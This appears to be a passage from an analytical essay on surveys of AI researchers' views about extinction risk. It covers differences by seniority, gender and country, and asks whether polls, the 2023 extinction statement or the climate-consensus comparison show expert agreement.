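The pattern is clearer for experience, with more experienced researchers less concerned. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, according to Grace and colleagues' preprint. If half of the respondents in the table had at least five years' experience, about 61% of the newer half must have given at least a 5% chance, seven points more than the experienced half. We can't tell from one survey whether researchers grow calmer with experience or the field has begun to attract more worried people.

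The pattern could also be chance, which is hard to rule out because the table doesn't include group sizes. The same appendix compares forecasts of when machines will outperform people, using only 229 respondents for the breakdown by citations and 208 for the one by time in the field. If the seniority figures come from a similarly small set, the groups with 10,000 citations or 20 years' experience may contain only a few dozen people each. With 50 people, the margin of error around 48% would be 14 points. Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude that seniority had little effect.

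In Gates's interviews, by contrast, the researchers who accepted two of the main arguments for AI risk had a noticeably higher h-index, a measure of how much someone has published and how often others cite that work, than those who rejected at least one. But typical h-indexes vary a lot between subfields, and the sample was young, with a median age of about 30.

Senior people surveyed on their own don't seem unusually worried or calm. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling company, in which 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. The optimistic share is similar to the 68% of conference authors who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

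In China, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) found that 72% of scholars with honours from leading Chinese AI and computing organizations said that strong AI poses an existential risk, compared with 68% of all respondents. Only about 60 honoured scholars answered, so the four-point difference is too small to show that the groups' views differ.

### Gender and minority status

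In the language survey, 46% of women called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. Women made up a quarter of the respondents, so the figure for everyone else must have been about 33%. The gap was larger for people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field, 53% of whom agreed, compared with about 30% of the rest.

Each of these groups had only 80 to 85 members, so both figures have a margin of error of about 11 points. Some of the women probably also counted themselves as an underrepresented minority, since the field is two thirds male, so the two findings are not independent.

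The correlation of 0.19 between minority status and the catastrophe statement is probably real, though the number of comparisons is a further reason for doubt. Michael and colleagues looked at 32 statements and roughly 70 personal characteristics, which makes more than 2,000 possible pairs. By chance alone, about 110 of those would pass the usual test for significance, but only one or two would have a correlation as strong as 0.19. At least ten did, so most of them are real.

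Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minorities are more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has disproportionately harmed them. They also suggest that minorities may expect powerful AI to hurt them more, or sooner, than other people. Both ideas are reasonable, but the survey doesn't test them, because the team didn't ask respondents whether AI had harmed them or what kind of catastrophe they had in mind.

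Another possible explanation is that some women called a catastrophe plausible because they distrusted AI systems in general, whether or not those systems had harmed people like them. Women in the survey were more critical of the field on several other subjects. 78% of women and 51% of men said that the carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern. Women were also less impressed by the technology, with 37% agreeing that a language model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 58% of men.

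Results from GovAI's 2019 survey suggest that the gender difference extends beyond catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues found that men rated 13 AI governance issues as less important than other respondents did, by an average of 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 3. That is slightly more than the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked issues. The result held after the team adjusted for employer and country and corrected for the number of comparisons. It is the firmest demographic finding in any of these surveys, even though 91% of the respondents were men. But the issues ranged from hiring bias to autonomous weapons, and someone who rates them all as more important isn't necessarily more afraid of losing control of AI.

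O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry about AI. This supports part of Michael and colleagues' explanation, since it suggests that women pay more attention to harms that fall on particular groups. It doesn't show that this attention leads to fear of catastrophe, and the paper doesn't report men's and women's views on existential risk separately.

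In the AI Impacts survey of conference authors, women appear to have been less likely than men to expect an extremely bad outcome or an extremely good one. This seems to contradict the language survey, but both results could be true. Suppose most women put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%, while more men answer either 0% or 50%. More women than men might then call a catastrophe plausible, but men would give more of the very high estimates. The AI Impacts result is also weak. It comes from fewer than 40 women if the team checked only the 369 respondents whose public records it had looked up.

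A future survey could test the track-record explanation by asking the same people about several dangers, such as an AI catastrophe, a natural pandemic and an asteroid impact. If women gave higher estimates than men for all of them, past harms from AI would be an unlikely cause of the gap. If the gap appeared only for AI, and shrank among women who had seen little harm from it, the explanation would be much more plausible.

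### Country

The most striking regional difference comes from AI Impacts. Conference authors who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, twice the figure for those who studied in North America or Europe. But on the broader question about how advanced AI will turn out, the Asian-educated authors were, if anything, more hopeful. Grace and colleagues report these medians:

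| Place of first degree | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

An "extremely bad" outcome includes extinction, so if people educated in Asia were really twice as worried about extinction, we would expect some sign of it in the last column. The mismatch may arise because people tend to give round numbers. If nobody answers between 5% and 10%, two almost identical groups could have medians of 5% and 10% because 49% of one and 51% of the other answer 10% or more. Comparing the share of each group that answered 10% or more would show whether the gap is real, and anyone with the public data could probably calculate it.

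Asian-educated authors also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Someone who expects powerful AI sooner may think there is less time to make it safe, so a higher extinction estimate from this group is plausible, but one pair of medians is not enough to establish the difference.

The gap, if it is real, is based on where people studied, not where they work. Of the 97 researchers Gates interviewed, 11 took their first degree in China, but only four worked there. Another 11 took theirs in India, but at most one worked there. In the United States, 27 had taken their first degree and 57 worked. A figure for people educated in Asia therefore covers many who live in California or London, and may not reflect opinion among researchers in China or India.

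GovAI's survey had too few respondents from each region to show much about regional differences. Zhang and colleagues found that people with first degrees from Asia rated keeping AI safe and aligned with human values as more important (2.51 out of 3) than those from Europe (2.23) or North America (2.18). But these averages come from 55, 42 and 36 people, and comparing several regions on 13 issues is likely to produce a few gaps this large by chance. On preventing critical failures of AI systems, the three regions' averages were within 0.15 points of each other. Across all issues together, neither place of study nor place of work made a statistically significant difference after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

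### Surveys in China

Surveys carried out within a country avoid the problem of where people studied, but the ones from China have other problems. Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, and 68% said that "strong AI", meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in every respect, poses existential risks to humans. Because the question was whether there is a risk, not how large it is, the result can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts figures, which look far less alarming.

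Most respondents weren't AI researchers. About 14% were AI scholars and another 15% developed AI technology, roughly 300 people in total. Respondents outside AI were more likely to see an existential risk, so the share among AI researchers and developers must be below the overall 68%. The team also posted the survey publicly and spread it through the messaging app WeChat, so the response rate can't be calculated.

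In the same survey, 77% said that strong AI should be developed, so at least 45% must have seen an existential risk and still supported development. About 69% also thought that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. When Zeng and Sun asked an open question about the risks of strong AI, the most common answers were about problems that would follow if people couldn't control it. UCL's respondents rarely mentioned loss of control, but UCL asked about AI in general, while Zeng and Sun told theirs to consider machines at least as capable as humans.

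Chinese scholars' public statements give a different impression. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which examined statements by scholars and officials, found that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had expressed concern about existential risk. One of them was Yi Zeng, who co-wrote the 2021 survey and has warned that a future superintelligence may see humans "as humans see ants today". This finding is compatible with the 68% who answered yes, since answering a survey question takes much less conviction than making a public warning. But a collection of quotations can't show how common a view is, especially when some of the people quoted also run the surveys.

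Chinese students seem less concerned. China Brief's *Survey* covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in the country, in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed that AI will do more good than harm. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This is useful evidence about educated young people in China, but most of them will never do AI research.

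International surveys include too few people from most Asian countries to show what researchers there think. About three of the 327 language researchers were in India and three in Japan. The UCL survey had many more, with roughly 300 respondents working in China and about 100 in India. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between researchers in the UK and the rest on any major issue, but they don't break down worries about existential risk by country.

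Doing so would probably not settle much. If researchers in China named existential risk as often as everyone else, about ten of the 300 would have named it, and chance alone could make that number five or 16. A probability question would reveal more because it would use every respondent's answer, not only the answers of the few who put extinction first.

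## What can be claimed about consensus

People who cite surveys of AI researchers often want to show that experts agree, since most of us have to rely on experts for things we can't check. But "consensus" can mean at least four things:

- near-unanimity, where almost everyone in a field accepts a claim
- a majority, where more than half do
- agreement that a question deserves attention, which people can share while giving very different answers to it
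- independent agreement on shared evidence, where people with different backgrounds and interests examine the same evidence and reach the same conclusion

Researchers who think AI is safe may still want its risks investigated, so even unanimous support for investigating them would not be evidence that a catastrophe will happen. People who argue about AI risk often cite this kind of agreement as if the researchers had said AI was unsafe.

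### When agreement is a reason to believe something

The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a demanding test in *How to identify a scientific fact* (Oxford University Press, 2022). A claim counts as an established fact if more than 95% of a large, diverse and international community of scientists accept it as a result of scientific work. Continental drift, for example, passes this test. Vickers argues that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned.

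A claim can fail the test and still be true. Branch (2024) notes in a review, *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, that passing the test is sufficient for accepting a claim but not necessary. Vickers thinks the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs hasn't quite passed yet. So falling short of 95% agreement wouldn't show that AI is safe.

No claim about the size of the risk comes close to 95% agreement. Among conference authors, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even the claim that the risk is more than negligible might not reach 95%, because at least one in twenty answered zero or close to it on the main extinction question. Vickers also requires scientists to state the claim without hedging. Giving a probability is a form of hedging, and someone who answers 5% thinks that AI probably won't cause extinction.

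Researchers don't seem to think they have a consensus about AI's future either. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines will outperform people at every task, 56% said a moderate amount or a lot.

Another philosopher, Boaz Miller, argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that agreement is a reason to believe a claim only if shared knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. Often something else explains it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. An influential paper had seemed to rule out bacteria, accepted theory implied that the stomach was too acidic for them, and drug companies had little interest in a cure that patients would need only once. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a joint report on radiation that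 hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would claim authority over the subject.

Miller thinks we can rule out such explanations when the people who agree share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. Miller doesn't require unanimity, and accepts that scientists have a consensus that HIV causes AIDS although a handful deny it.

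AI researchers don't share standards of evidence about extinction. Some put a lot of weight on theoretical arguments about how goal-directed systems behave, while others want to see serious harm from real systems first. Some groups also lack social diversity. Miller imagines varied, convincing studies that all find passive smoking harmless, then asks what we should think on learning that tobacco companies had supported every one. For a similar reason, agreement among safety specialists who belong to the same social movement should count for less, even if nobody paid them to agree.

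A poll would be weak evidence of knowledge even if nearly everyone gave the same answer. Miller discusses Steve Fuller's view that polls are the standard example of "accidental" consensus. Respondents reach their answers separately and for their own reasons, pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way, and rewording the question can change how many people agree.

### What the climate figure counted

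Climate science is the usual model of an expert consensus, and the usual figure is that 97% of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. One well-known source of that figure counted papers, not people. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013) sorted the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011:

| Position on human-caused warming | Share of abstracts |
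|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 32.6% |
| Rejected it | 0.7% |
| Uncertain about the cause | 0.3% |
| Took no position | 66.4% |

Of the roughly 4,000 abstracts that took a position, 97% is the share that endorsed human-caused warming. Leaving out the other two thirds of the papers is reasonable because a paper about coral reefs, for example, has little reason to restate the cause of global warming in its abstract. The research team also invited authors to rate their own papers. Only 35.5% of those papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. A later count, *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000.

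Polls of scientists give similar results to the counts of papers, especially polls of experts. According to Monash Lens (2021), a 2009 survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman found 80% agreement among Earth scientists overall, and more among those with greater climate expertise. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) found 91% to 100% agreement about ten years later, including 98.7% among 153 confirmed climate experts.

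A poll of forecasts about AI is a different kind of evidence from the climate literature, and better sampling wouldn't change that. The climate papers deal with the cause of warming that scientists have already measured, and they had to present evidence that others could check. According to *Isn't there a lot of disagreement among climate scientists about global warming?*, 751 experts from more than 60 countries then assessed this literature for the 2021 report of the UN's climate panel, citing over 14,000 papers. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction doesn't have to explain how they reached that number, and nobody has ever observed such an event.

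The 97% figure also doesn't cover how bad global warming will get. The closest match to the AI question is whether climate change will end civilization. Climate scientists could disagree about that while agreeing about the cause of warming. Similarly, almost all AI researchers would probably agree that AI systems sometimes do things their developers didn't intend, and still give very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

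Counting AI papers would measure consensus less accurately than polling researchers. Most papers that take a position on extinction probably come from people who study it because they are worried. If 300 papers called the risk serious, 10 dismissed it and 50,000 never mentioned it, the method from the climate study would produce a 97% consensus.

### Three claims based on surveys

The claim that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction comes from the AI Impacts survey. The strongest true version is that at least half of the conference authors who answered the main question in 2023 put the chance of extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more. A 5% chance of that is not trivial, so the claim describes the respondents fairly. Extending it to most AI researchers requires assuming that those who didn't reply were about as worried. "A large share of AI researchers"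 is much safer than "most".

The most the UCL survey supports is that, in 2024, 3.4% of AI researchers named existential risk as their single biggest worry, and perhaps another 8% named a closely related fear. It doesn't show that only 3% worry about existential risk, because researchers who named something else may worry about it too. O'Donovan and colleagues write that 3% "prioritise" existential risks, which is much closer to what they asked. Someone who ignored the difference could claim that 97% of AI researchers aren't worried about extinction, which would sound like the climate consensus, but the survey wouldn't support it.

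In 2022, 36% of language researchers who took a side called it plausible that AI decisions could cause a nuclear-scale catastrophe. This doesn't support the third claim, that a third of language researchers expect such a catastrophe, because someone can consider an outcome plausible without expecting it.

### The 2023 extinction statement

People who claim that experts agree extinction risk should be a global priority usually rely on a list of signatures. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that it had more than 350 signatories at launch.

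The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes as the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the press release. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so they are presumably genuine.

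Not all signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are AI experts. The statement lists some as "AI Scientists" and others as "Other Notable Figures", a group that includes Bill Gates, a member of Congress and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* also names the musician Grimes as a signatory.

The list of signatories is excellent evidence that concern about extinction extended beyond the fringes of AI research. The organizers wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts took severe risks seriously. But the press release also described the signatories as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, and a list of signatures can't establish that.

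The list also cannot show what share of the field agrees, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier*.

A signature doesn't show that the person believes in the risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He ended the post by resolving to stop signing group statements.

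This is a common weakness of joint statements. Miller cites an analysis of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, where delegates could agree on a document partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" remained open to interpretation. Interviews can help show what signatories meant. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of a different open letter, which called for a pause on advanced AI development, and had them all approve the account of their views. Interviewing a random sample of the extinction statement's signatories in the same way would show how many read it as Schneier did.

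The most that can be claimed is that hundreds of prominent people, including many leading AI scientists, publicly called extinction risk from AI a global priority in 2023. Showing that experts in general agree would require asking a random sample of them about that statement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that the results would depend on the wording. Almost four in five respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

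### Whose opinion should count?

Any claim of consensus about AI risk depends heavily on who counts as an expert. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 5% among conference authors, whose estimate also included permanent disempowerment. Some safety specialists give far higher numbers. The choice of experts matters less in climate science, where even the broad group of Earth scientists reached 80% agreement.

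The argument for counting everyone who publishes on AI is that they weren't selected for their views on extinction. They are also a large and varied group, so a shared employer or ideology is less likely to explain any agreement among them. But most of them don't study extinction risk. A specialist in medical imaging may know little about how a much more capable AI would behave, just as a geologist who looks for oil may know little about the atmosphere. The 80% figure for Earth scientists understated the agreement among climate specialists.

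People who build the strongest systems know things that outsiders don't, including what unreleased models can do, so they should be among the first to notice if AI becomes dangerous. They also profit from AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that most signatories of the extinction statement were probably sincere, but that warning about a hypothetical threat costs companies less than dealing with the harm AI already does. He added that "doomsaying is great marketing". The builders' financial interest is a good reason to check their opinions against other evidence, but it doesn't show whether their risk estimates are too high or too low. In Miller's tobacco example, companies fund studies that call their product harmless, whereas AI executives have signed a statement warning that theirs could cause extinction.

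Agreement on global warming generally rises with expertise, and Myers and colleagues found that it reached 100% among confirmed experts with at least 20 recent papers on climate change. The comparison with climate seems to support giving more weight to the views of AI safety specialists, who have spent years on arguments that most AI researchers have met only briefly. But the comparison fails if people become safety specialists because they are already worried. The same problem arises in philosophy, where most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion believe in God. Atheists can reasonably reply that believers are more likely to choose that subject.

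Specialists' estimates also depend partly on claims about machine learning, which other researchers may understand just as well. In Field's survey, safety researchers' agreement that existing methods can produce AGI averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 among academics, though only about seven safety researchers seem to have answered.

Trained forecasters earned their reputation by making accurate predictions, and most have no career stake in whether AI is dangerous. But they made those predictions about events months or a few years away, and nobody can build a track record on human extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with beliefs about existential risk. Many forecasters also know much less about AI than the other groups do.

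Estimating the risk takes knowledge of AI, the safety arguments, how governments and companies respond to danger, and forecasting. Each group is strong in only some of these, so none can be called "the experts" without qualification, and a claim that experts agree about AI risk should name the group. Agreement among all four would be impressive because their likely biases differ. For now, the typical member of each group puts the risk above zero, but the groups agree on little else.

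### Why a risk can deserve attention without agreement on its size

A risk above zero can justify some action, even among people who disagree widely about its size. Imagine five researchers who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Even 0.1% amounts to eight million expected deaths. Suppose a $10 billion research program would reduce the risk by a hundredth of its size. On the lowest estimate, it would save 80,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. Rich countries often spend far more than that to prevent a death, so all five researchers have good reason to support the program.

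Now suppose that a long pause in AI development would halve the risk, but would also delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million people:

| Estimated chance of extinction | Expected deaths the pause prevents | More than the 50 million it costs? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 million | No |
| 1% | 40 million | No |
| 5% | 200 million | Yes |
| 20% | 800 million | Yes |
| 50% | 2 billion | Yes |

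The researchers all support the research program but split three to two on the pause, so campaigners couldn't fairly cite the support for research as support for a pause. The disagreement is also a reason for more research, because a study showing whose estimate was closest would help decide about the pause.

An estimate above zero doesn't always justify the spending. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be eight, and the $10 billion program would save less than a tenth of a life on average. The argument also depends on the program working. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% but that safety research is useless has no reason to pay for it.

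Critics of the extinction statement raise the harder problem of limited money and attention. Calo points out that the word "priority" implies a choice between problems. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that most signatories probably think runaway AI is still some way off, and that more urgent risks from AI should therefore get more weight. The calculation above doesn't answer them, because it compares the research program with doing nothing. Deciding whether extinction risk should come ahead of bias or job losses would require estimating how much good the same $10 billion could do on each, and researchers' probabilities of extinction are only one part of that estimate.
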